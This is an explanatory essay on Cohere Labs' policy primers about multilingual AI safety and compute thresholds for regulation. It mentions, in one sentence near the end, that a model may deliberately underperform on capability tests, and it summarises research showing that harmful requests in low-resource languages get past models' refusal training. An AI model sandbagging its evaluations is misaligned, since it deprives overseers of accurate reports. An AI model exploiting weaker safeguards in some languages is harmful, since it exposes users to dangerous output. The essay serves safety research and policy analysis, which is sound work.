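# Cohere Labs' policy primers on multilingual AI safety and compute thresholds

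## The primers, their authors and the ideas they assume

Cohere Labs is the research arm of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and sells them to businesses and governments. In 2024 the lab, then called Cohere For AI, published three policy primers, which are short papers that summarise research for people who make or advise on policy. In the two primers on language, the lab argues that AI models work worse, and behave less safely, for people who speak languages other than a few dominant ones. The third primer is about compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs that place extra duties on an AI model if training it took more than a certain amount of computation. The lab argues that this amount is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

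### The lab and its people

Cohere Labs traces its history to 2017, when a group of friends, classmates and engineers started a research collaboration called for.ai so that people early in their careers could work with experienced researchers. Two of them, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. The group restarted in June 2022 as a dedicated research lab called Cohere For AI, and took its present name in April 2025. The lab has paid staff and a large community of outside researchers. Cohere put the community at over 1,500 people in 107 countries in an early statement to the US Senate, and the lab now counts 4,500 members in 150 countries. The lab's Aya project, an international effort to build open multilingual models and datasets, covers 101 languages and supplies much of the evidence in the language primers.

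BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* describes Cohere Labs as Cohere's non-profit research division, but non-profit status does not make the lab independent of the company. Since 2025, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, has overseen the lab while also directing the company's research and product development.

Three people matter most for the primers. Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher, led the lab from 2022 to 2025, and all the publications came out in that time. According to the World Economic Forum's *Sara Hooker* profile, she now runs Adaption Labs, which she co-founded to build "extremely efficient, adaptable systems", an aim that fits her doubts about scale. Aidan Peppin was the lab's policy lead. He is the named contact on the thresholds primer and the first author of the last of the 2024 primers, and he hosted the lab's series of talks on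 AI governance. Marzieh Fadaee, who came to the lab in 2023 from research on machine translation and search, succeeded Hooker in September 2025. Asked in World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026) what people most often get wrong about building AI for a global audience, she answered "Maybe that scaling solves everything", which connects the primers' two subjects.

### The publications in order

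- June 2024: Cohere Labs' *The AI Language Gap* (2024), credited to the lab's team as a whole, explains why leading models cover only a small percentage of the world's more than 7,000 languages and offers policymakers four suggestions, among them to fund multilingual research and support the making of datasets.
- July 2024: Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the case against relying on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, and refers readers for the technical detail to a longer essay, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).
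- December 2024: Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Safety*, review ways to make a model's protections hold across languages, drawing largely on the lab's own experiments, and end with five recommendations.
- May 2025: *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), a research paper whose authors call it a primer, merges the two language primers; some of its authors worked for the lab and others for the company.

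These appear to be all of the primers. The most recent entries in Cohere Labs' *Research Papers*, from September and October 2026, include work on safe refusals in African languages and on teams of coding agents, but no new primer. The lab's policy work in 2026 turned instead to evidence about jobs. In Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), the lab warns policymakers against relying on a much-cited 2023 estimate of how many American workers have tasks that AI could do.

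### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and has it predict each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and styles, and it learns each language to the extent that the text contains it. A pre-trained model can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

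The developer therefore trains the model further, on far less data. Instruction fine-tuning uses example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version. Much of a model's safety behaviour comes from these later stages. For instance, a developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with polite refusals.

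Both of the lab's arguments depend on this division between pre-training and the later stages of training. As Peppin and colleagues point out, the data for instruction and preference training is almost entirely in English, so a model can learn a language in pre-training without receiving safety training in that language. The later stages also improve a model without necessarily adding much compute. Cohere's thresholds primer lists instruction fine-tuning and human feedback among the methods that raise capability this way, along with access to outside tools and step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning uses inference-time compute, which is the computation done when somebody uses the finished model and is not counted in training compute.

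### Counting the operations

The unit in these laws is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. (Engineers also use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. The thresholds concern a total.) Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a fair idea of the total for a language model, because a simple rule of thumb gives it:

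training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token of text. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the figure rises to 3.6 × 10^25. The rule is approximate, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

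The 2024 texts were written with two laws in mind. The first was the executive order on AI that President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the "first living example" of a compute threshold. The order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. (President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.) The second was the EU's AI Act, which the European institutions adopted on 13 June 2024, weeks before the thresholds primer appeared. Its threshold for general-purpose models is 10^25. The larger of the two imaginary models above would cross the European threshold but stay well under the American one. To reach 10^26 at that size, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. Crossing a threshold brings reporting duties and closer scrutiny, but does not make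 a model illegal. Few models were known to have crossed either threshold when the primer came out.

Regulators use compute, an indirect measure, partly because they cannot examine every model closely and need a way to pick out the ones that deserve the effort. Cohere's primer acknowledges the advantages of compute for this purpose. It is a number that can be applied to very different systems, and outsiders can check it. It is also available early, because a developer has to budget for hardware before a training run and so knows roughly how much compute the run will use before anyone can test the model. The case for a threshold assumes that more compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk. The European Commission justified its own threshold by saying that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". Hooker and the primer dispute both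 assumptions.

### What Cohere stands to gain

Cohere has a commercial interest in both arguments. It sells chat and search models that its product documentation describes as working in several languages. Cohere Labs is asking governments to put resources into multilingual research and datasets, a field where its parent company competes.

It is harder to tell where Cohere's interest lies on thresholds. The company is subject to AI rules, particularly European ones, and its exposure to them is growing. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to combine with the German company Aleph Alpha and, once regulators approve, to keep headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. The thresholds primer includes the point that multilingual models need extra compute for each language they cover, so a single threshold for all models may burden them unfairly. That point directly suits a company like Cohere.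 Two of the primer's examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, Command R+ and Aya 23, are Cohere's own. But the argument also works against the company's interest, because if models below the threshold can be as risky as those above it, regulators have a reason to look harder at developers of small models.

The company itself also takes part in politics. The IJF, a Canadian investigative outlet, found that Cohere had spent about $1 million on lobbying in Canada, the US, Europe and the UK since 2023, and had received nearly $250 million in funding from the Canadian government. In August 2025 Cohere and the government signed a memorandum on using AI in public services, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). Gomez, the chief executive, argues that a "small group of companies in Silicon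 Valley" should not be left in charge of AI safety, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Cohere has used the lab in this campaign too, contrasting its grants and open research with "AI cartels" in a December 2026 post.

Cohere set out its position on risk in its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, published in February 2025. The company says it concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". This is close to the position of the thresholds primer, which warned that compute rules could push safety teams towards "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks". Cohere describes how other developers set thresholds for catastrophic dangers, such as help with nuclear weapons or a model copying itself, and objects that the research behind them is immature. It argues that studies of biological weapons look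 at access to information but neglect the other steps that lead to an attack, and that they fail to compare language models systematically with the internet.

Cohere judges harms by where its customers use the models. It rates discriminatory results from a tool that summarises job applications "high" for both likelihood and severity. Cohere gives malicious code a severity of "high to very high" but a low likelihood, reasoning that businesses control what their staff may do with company systems. The company acknowledges that the same model in a public chatbot would have a different risk profile. It also says that it tests for harmful output in the languages its customers do business in, and it counts a model refusing to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones as a possible harm.

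The framework's test for releasing a model is its weakest part. Cohere considers a model safe to launch when evaluations find no significant decline from the previous version, and calls this its "bright line". Comparing a model with the previous version can catch a broken safeguard, but it can't show that the previous version was safe enough, and it may miss dangers from new capabilities that nobody has written a test for. In May 2024 Cohere and other developers had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each company should state the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, but the framework contains no such level for catastrophic risks.

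## The language gap and why it is a safety problem

The language gap is the difference in AI models' performance and safety between a few dominant languages and the rest. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little good digital text or research support, however many people speak it. Hausa, for example, counts as low-resource even though it has far more speakers than Dutch, which counts as high-resource.

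### What the gap consists of

The most basic part of the language gap is coverage, or whether a developer has made any effort to support a language. Easily available text exists for only about 1,500 of the world's languages, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, and the lab's own Aya 101 model covers 101. Coverage is also hard to establish, because few developers list the languages they support and text from the web always includes languages that nobody chose to include. The paper gives the example of Mistral, a French developer that claimed support for a handful of languages while people used its models in many others.

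The language gap also affects cost, which is easier to overlook. Developers usually charge by the token, and a model's set of tokens reflects the text its developer used to create that set. A common English word takes one token, while a word in a script that was rare in that text may take many. ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in some non-Latin scripts than in English. A paragraph that takes three times as many tokens in one language as in another costs three times as much to process, and the answer arrives more slowly.

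Quality in languages other than English has improved a great deal, at least among the top models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average score of 94.0 percent across 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Cohere Labs and its partners released in 2024. The average could hide poor results in some languages, and the exam covers only a small share of the world's 7,000 languages. Still, a score that high makes a general inability to work outside English unlikely.

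Good scores on Global-MMLU are weaker evidence of cultural fit. The test is based on MMLU, an English test with questions from 57 subjects, including American history and law. Developers had routinely machine-translated MMLU to test other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged by majority vote that 28 percent of these required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe.

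In the lab's later accounts, Peppin and colleagues describe the 28 percent as questions that require knowledge of Western culture, while the 2025 paper describes them as questions that require culture-specific knowledge. The inconsistency began in the original paper, where Singh and colleagues use the "Western" wording in their introduction and the broader definition in their analysis. The broader definition is correct, since more than half of these questions required only geographic knowledge. The skew matters for anyone choosing a model, because when Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on only the culturally sensitive questions, the order changed more than it did on the neutral ones.

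### Why the gap sustains itself

Models are weak in languages with little training text. Developers now use existing models to write training data for new ones, which produces more good data in English but poor or unusable data in poorly covered languages. Developers also use models to grade answers, because paying people to judge thousands of them is slow and expensive. A model that is weak in Amharic can't reliably tell a better Amharic answer from a worse one. A team working on Amharic therefore has less data to train on and can't be sure whether a change has helped, while English models keep improving.

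*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* calls this a vicious cycle. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper supports its separate steps and does not measure whether the gap widens over time. The 2026 exam scores suggest that a rich developer can escape the cycle for at least a few dozen languages.

Smaller groups have a harder time, because places short of text are often short of computing power too. Hooker and two colleagues named this the "low-resource double bind" in 2021. A team with plenty of compute can make up for some of the missing text by generating, translating and filtering data, and a team with excellent text needs less compute to get a good model, but a team that lacks both can do neither. In parts of Africa and Southeast Asia, even testing somebody else's model is a serious expense.

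The lab met other obstacles in its Aya project, which drew on 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries. Power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but fell silent when civil war broke out. Nearly half the people who used the project's data-collection site were on phone browsers, so a desktop-only tool would have excluded many of them. Funding for datasets does little about these obstacles unless it also pays for the people and tools behind the datasets.

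### The safety argument

According to the primers, developers train and test their safeguards mostly in English. These safeguards only partly carry over to other languages, so people who use those languages encounter more harmful output. The gap puts everyone at risk, because a model is open to users of every language and a weakness in any one language makes the whole model less safe.

The first claim has good support. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications. Of those from 2024, 118 dealt only with English and 35 did not. Of the 20 multilingual models it examined, five came with any account of multilingual safety work. Three of the survey's five authors worked at Cohere Labs, so it is a wider check on the primers but not an independent one. But recent practice at another company fits the pattern. Anthropic tested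 Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge in 42 languages and its handling of harmful requests in seven: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It published one combined figure for the seven, so outsiders cannot compare them.

*All Languages Matter* (2023), an early study of whether safety protections carry over between languages, tested four widely used models and found that each was less safe in every other language tested than in English. The primers rely more on *The Language Barrier* (2024), in which Shen, Tan and colleagues put the same harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They classified the answers as harmful, harmless or irrelevant, then calculated the harmful rate excluding the irrelevant ones.

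| Languages | Harmful rate, average | Range | Relevant answers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine high-resource | about 1% | 0–2% | over 99% |
| Nine low-resource | 30% | 25–38% | 74% |

Shen and colleagues give the low-resource rate as 35 percent in their text, but their results for the separate languages average 30 percent. About a quarter of the low-resource answers were irrelevant, so the harmful share of all answers was lower still, roughly 22 percent. GPT-4 sorted the answers using English translations, which adds some error. These problems are far too small to account for the gap.

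Shen and colleagues then looked for the cause in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Before safety training, it gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource languages (77 percent) and low-resource ones (80 percent). Meta's safety-trained version reduced the rate to 36 percent in high-resource languages but only to 57 percent in low-resource ones. When the researchers ran their own fine-tuning on translated safety examples, safety again improved less in the low-resource languages. They concluded that the bottleneck lies in pre-training, because safety training is less effective in a language the model has barely learned. If they are right, translated safety data will achieve little in a language until the model is also trained on more ordinary text in that language.

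GPT-4 and Llama 2 are long out of date, and results from newer models are mixed. *MPO* (2025), which proposes its own training method, found that three open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba were less safe in lower-resource languages. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training a model in English to reduce bias and toxicity partly carries over to other languages, but often makes the model less fluent in them.

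*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the pattern of activity inside models that accompanies a refusal in English. In most combinations of a model with Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, harmful requests produced less than 10 percent of that signal. The models represented literal translations and locally adapted versions of a request as nearly identical in meaning, so they seem to have registered the content without triggering the refusal. However, a weak internal signal does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer. In single-question tests of recent models, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that language did not significantly predict harmful answers, although it did affect how often answers were irrelevant.

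The GPT-4 figures therefore should not be used to describe today's models. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) also points out that when a model handles a language badly, an evaluation can mistake broken grammar for a safety failure. Even so, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found a persistent gap. The most defensible reading is that safeguards have been less reliable in poorly covered languages, by a margin that varies widely with the model and the test.

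The evidence is thinnest on whether ordinary people come to harm. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which low-resource languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content, even when the user wasn't trying to provoke it. They also describe an open OpenAI model that presented toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa. A Hausa speaker could receive that advice after an innocent question. But these are laboratory findings, and neither measures how often such answers reach real users.

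The claim that everyone is exposed depends less on measurement. Someone who misuses a model may not speak the same language as the person harmed, so English speakers also have a stake in how a model behaves in Hausa. This becomes more pressing as models improve. A model that writes fluently in 42 languages can do more good in them than its predecessors could, but also more damage wherever its safeguards lag behind.

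### What the lab tried

Cohere Labs' first remedy was safety context distillation, in which one model learns safe behaviour from another's answers. For Aya 101, the researchers took harmful prompts that others had published and had a "teacher" model write varied refusals. They machine-translated this material into 101 languages, paired the safe answers with the original prompts and fine-tuned Aya on the result. Human experts judged that harmful answers to hostile prompts fell by 78 to 89 percent. This reduction is relative, so a model that had answered harmfully 80 times in 100 would still do so about 9 to 18 times.

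Peppin and colleagues say that this lowered the general quality of the model's output, but *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, which summarizes several of the lab's techniques together, says that they maintained quality. The earlier, more specific statement is more trustworthy for Aya 101. The result also fits poorly with Shen and colleagues' disappointing experience with translated safety examples, possibly because Aya's developers built it for 101 languages, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from English.

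Translated refusals cover only the dangers that somebody thought of in the original language. The lab therefore paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write their own harmful prompts, which is known as red-teaming. The writers translated each prompt into English and labelled the harm as global, if people anywhere would recognise it, or local, if it depends on a particular culture or history.

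The word "banana", an example from Yong and colleagues, shows why the label is needed. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a funny rhyme calling a classmate a banana. In most places this is harmless teasing, but in some communities "banana" is a slur for an Asian person whom the speaker considers too Westernised (yellow outside, white inside), and the chatbot would be helping a bully. A request for help with poisoning the classmate, by contrast, is harmful in any language. A list of English swear words won't contain "banana", and a test that translates the request into a language where the word means only the fruit would record a safe answer and miss the problem. Refusing every request that mentions bananas would be absurd, so the model has to learn from people who know when the word is an insult.

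Using this dataset, the lab compared fine-tuning on good answers with preference training. Both significantly reduced harmful output across languages while maintaining general performance. Training on local harms also reduced global ones, which Peppin and colleagues take as a sign that the two kinds of harm share something a model can learn. This is the lab's most useful finding for policy because it suggests that money spent on one community's concerns also protects others. However, the primer gives no figures for this effect, and none of the eight languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, where protections appear weakest.

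Model merging addresses the loss of quality. Developers train separate models, for instance one for safety and one for general tasks, and combine their parameters into a single model. In the lab's comparison, merging generally did better on both safety and overall performance than the usual approach of training one model on a mixture of all the data. It also takes far less compute than further training.

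### What the lab asks of policymakers

The lab's recommendations changed little between the primers. In their fullest form, in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, they come under three headings:

- **Datasets.** Governments should encourage open test sets, some translated so that results are comparable across languages and some written locally, and should fund long-term work by human annotators in endangered languages.
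- **Transparency.** They should encourage developers to report which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each, and should check published safety reports for the languages they leave out.
- **Research.** They should fund multilingual research and give safety researchers access to computing power, above all in regions that have little.

The December 2024 primer adds that safety work should cover every language in which a developer deploys a model, and should continue throughout training instead of coming at the end.

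The lab asks that transparency be encouraged, while others want it required. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, which tested five models in the 24 official languages of the EU, proposes mandatory assessments of what models can do in each language and where they are vulnerable. Cohere, the lab's parent company, would have to carry out these assessments itself, so the lab's softer request suits it. That request is also the weaker policy, given how few developers have reported this information voluntarily.

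### Objections and replies

No government can pay for safety work in thousands of languages, and the primers do not say which should come first. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety testing, based on available text, model performance, national AI policies and community feedback. But readiness depends on what a language already has, so using it to set priorities would put the least served speakers last. It may be better to start with languages whose speakers already depend on AI, a far smaller job than testing all 7,000. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, reports that health, legal and government services in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries use leading AI systems at scale without safety tests in the languages of the people they serve.

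Critics of translated data have a stronger case. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that makers of safety filters now report covering up to 119 languages, with data that relies heavily on machine translation from English. Such totals can mislead. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. In one, the Hausa translations fell below the quality standard its creators had set, while the Swahili translations passed comfortably. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content that was originally written in Hausa or Swahili.

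The lab concedes that translation introduces errors and can strip a prompt of its harmful meaning, but argues that for rare languages the extra volume outweighs the loss of quality. It also says people should correct the translations in any test that others rely on heavily. Outside evidence is mixed. In work that Lemofouet and colleagues review, 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi translations did at least as well in training as 200,000 unfiltered ones, but the makers of a Singaporean content filter found that naive translation made their filter worse. Filtered translations seem a reasonable source of bulk training data, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model safe because they miss local harms that nobody wrote down in English.

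Adding languages can also make a model worse, because they all share its limited parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, and it is related to the lab's complaint that compute thresholds penalise multilingual models. The lab's answer to this problem is its results on merging and an experiment in which preference training in more languages improved overall performance. But the trade-off seems to remain, since the lab's own Aya Expanse, the successor to Aya 101, covers only 23 languages.

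Much of the primers' evidence comes from the lab itself, which has an interest in the conclusion. This hardly weakens the case that the gap exists, because Shen and colleagues worked at Johns Hopkins University and the 2026 review had no authors from Cohere. Other groups have also built remedies, including a filter for nine languages, most of them Southeast Asian, that raised the rate of successful defence by 48 percent over Meta's Llama Guard. But policymakers have only the lab's own reports as evidence for the large drop in Aya 101's harmful answers and the benefit of training on local harms, and both findings date from models that are now at least two years old.

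## Why Hooker says training compute is a poor measure of risk

Hooker disputes both assumptions behind compute thresholds, that more compute makes models more capable and that more capable models are riskier. She also doubts that any fixed number of operations can identify the models that need scrutiny. Her essay calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and the lab's primer makes the same case more mildly. The fullest reply is *Training Compute Thresholds*, published the same year by Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They grant that she identifies real problems but say that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. Heim had commented on a draft of Hooker's essay.

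### Compute and capability

Hooker accepts that scale has brought large gains. She thinks companies favour it partly because it is less risky than an untried idea, and that its success has hidden how much progress comes from elsewhere, such as better data. Removing duplicate and useless pages leaves less text to train on, so it can lower the operation count without making the model worse. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, also makes the small model much better than its own compute would suggest, because that figure leaves out the large model's training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which still relies on Hooker's critique, lists distillation among the ways to stay under a threshold.

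A new architecture, or basic network design, could make a threshold even less reliable. Current training methods show a model every example about equally often and reduce its average error, so it learns common patterns quickly and rare ones slowly. According to Hooker, a much bigger model improves mostly on the rare cases, so scaling up uses a lot of compute to learn a small part of the data. If somebody invented a design that learned those cases with little compute, a model trained with 10^25 operations could do far more than a 2024 model trained with the same number. Heim and Koessler agree that such a change would make compute a weaker guide, but expect it to happen gradually.

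Training totals also leave out inference-time compute, such as having a model generate many answers and keeping the best. Both sides cite a 2023 estimate that these techniques, along with fine-tuning and other additions after the main training run, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the low end, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^25. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators allow for this by setting the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would. They doubt that such additions let a model overtake others with far more compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on large models.

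Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, the best daily scores rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in two years. She also names small models that beat giants. Meta's Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi, and the lab's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B, which an international research collaboration released in 2022. The number in each name is the parameter count in billions, and parameters are not compute. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives these totals:

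| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Falcon used about five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B and still performed worse, which supports Hooker's argument. The BLOOM example doesn't support it, because BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but was trained on so little text that it took only about half the compute. An 8-billion-parameter model would match BLOOM's compute with 8 trillion tokens, so Aya 23's better performance is not evidence that less compute can beat more. The leaderboard trend has the same flaw, because a cap of 13 billion parameters does not cap compute. Developers were training small models on more and more text, which probably explains part of the rise.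 All three models in the table also fall below both legal thresholds, so none of them is a case where a threshold would have applied to the wrong model.

Heim and Koessler make a narrower claim than the one Hooker disputes. They say that, for a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model. Comparing Falcon 180B with a model released seven months later doesn't test that claim, because methods had improved in between. Compute may separate strong models from weak ones at any one time, even as the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps rising. Hooker's evidence is therefore much stronger against a fixed compute threshold than against compute itself as a measure.

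### Capability and risk

The two sides agree more about the link between capability and danger than their tone suggests. Cohere's primer compares measuring AI risk by compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital notes. Toxic or sensitive training data can make even a weak model harmful. Hooker also gives the example of two models with identical operation counts, only one of which has had safety training.

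Heim and Koessler accept all this. They say that compute correlates with the error a model makes in predicting text, that this error correlates with capability, and that capability correlates with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", citing Hooker. They also note that greater capability can reduce some risks, because a more accurate and robust model fails less often.

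They disagree largely about which harms a threshold should address. Heim and Koessler want it only for large-scale harm. They would deal with a biased hiring tool through rules on how people use AI, and with privacy or copyright violations through rules for every model. The primer objects that models below the thresholds already produce toxic text. That is a good reason to have other rules as well, but the EU's law already has some. Safety training is a harder case because it changes a model's risk without changing its compute total. But a regulator can't know whether the training worked without testing the model, and the threshold is meant to decide which models to test.

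### What scaling laws can predict

To justify a particular compute threshold, a government would need to know which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Hooker argues that scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, have a good record only for predicting a model's loss from its training compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Specific abilities often improve irregularly, although code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Many scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models, and policymakers want to project further ahead than engineers planning their next run.

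Smooth progress can produce a sudden ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish about 1 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Anyone who counted only finished tasks would see almost no success and then a sudden jump. Heim and Koessler recognise this problem, and say it is difficult to find a smoother measure that would give warning.

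Hooker is right that neither government gave a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a nearby number. She concludes that the evidence can't support an exact line. Heim and Koessler reply that regulators act because large new models might be dangerous, before anyone knows that they are. On this precautionary view, a somewhat arbitrary line is acceptable, provided that crossing it leads only to closer scrutiny of the model.

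### Problems of counting

Even the operation count is ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its specialised parts. The laws did not specify whether to count the training of every part, and Hooker recommends counting all of it, since the final performance depends on every part. Many products also chain several models together. If three models each took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, none would reach the European threshold, but the combined system would pass it at 1.2 × 10^25. Assigning a total is even harder when one developer downloads another's model and continues training it.

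Cohere Labs concedes in its primer that mixtures and chains are not an "insurmountable issue" and asks for common standards. Heim and Koessler are less worried, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of two is about six months of growth, which matters less for a threshold meant to catch the largest models than for a company just below it.

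The biology threshold in the 2023 American executive order supports Hooker's argument better. The model xTrimoPGLM was trained with six times the threshold of 10^23 operations, but as far as she could see, it did not pose a clearly new kind of risk. The threshold also applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler themselves are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a low threshold would cover many small laboratories. Data quality also matters more to the tools' performance.

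The lab is right in principle that thresholds penalise multilingual models, but a model the size of Aya 23 8B would need about 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, more than ten times what Llama-3 8B had. Large companies would cross the threshold whether or not they added languages. The penalty could matter to a mid-sized developer whose model is already close to the threshold, but neither Hooker nor the primer gives an example.

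### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of thresholds does not claim that compute measures risk. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter". They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, and that the test results should then determine any further safeguards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, takes the same position. Other laws use thresholds in this way. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create for society, even though a user count does not measure harm.

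Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error for a filter than catching a harmless one, because no test follows. When the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses time and money on tests but can then ask for relief, as the EU's law allows. Hooker's point about small, capable models therefore still holds despite this defence. Heim and Koessler can answer it only by lowering the threshold, which they say would add a "margin of safety" but burden more developers.

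There are good reasons not to start with capability tests. Nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a compute threshold can require a developer to protect the model against theft from the first day of training. Test results can change with the wording of a question, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Companies can choose flattering tests, and a model may deliberately underperform.

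Cohere's primer concedes much of this. It says thresholds are not "entirely without merit", notes that many of their supporters know compute is an imperfect proxy, and recommends other measures to "complement" it. Heim and Koessler also want compute combined with other evidence. The remaining dispute is over whether compute alone should determine which models get a closer look.

### A threshold that moves

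Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a dynamic one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income and so rises with wages. Regulators could rank general models separately from specialized ones, such as biological models, and could change the index as their concerns changed.

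If developers released 200 models in a year, 10 to 20 would face scrutiny. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number and would gain experience on models that people already use. But the number depends on what counts as a model. If hobbyists published another 800 modified versions of existing models, the quota would rise to between 50 and 100, although the risk might not have changed. A percentage also doesn't reflect how dangerous the models are overall. If half of the 200 models could help someone build a weapon, at least 80 would escape scrutiny. If all were harmless, regulators would still have to examine at least 10.

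Averaging scores can also hide a serious danger. A model that scores 95 out of 100 on dangerous biological knowledge and 40 on two other measures averages about 58, so it ranks below a model that scores 60 on all three. Hooker's advice to choose benchmarks for the risks that governments care about would help, but a high score on any one serious danger should probably be enough to classify a model as high-risk.

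The biggest problem with Hooker's scheme is that a developer can't know before training how its model will score, let alone how it will rank against models that competitors have yet to release. A regulator could solve the ranking problem by publishing a cutoff based on the previous year's models, but the developer still wouldn't know its own model's score until training ended. The scheme can therefore work for duties that apply before or after release, but not for a requirement to secure a model during training.

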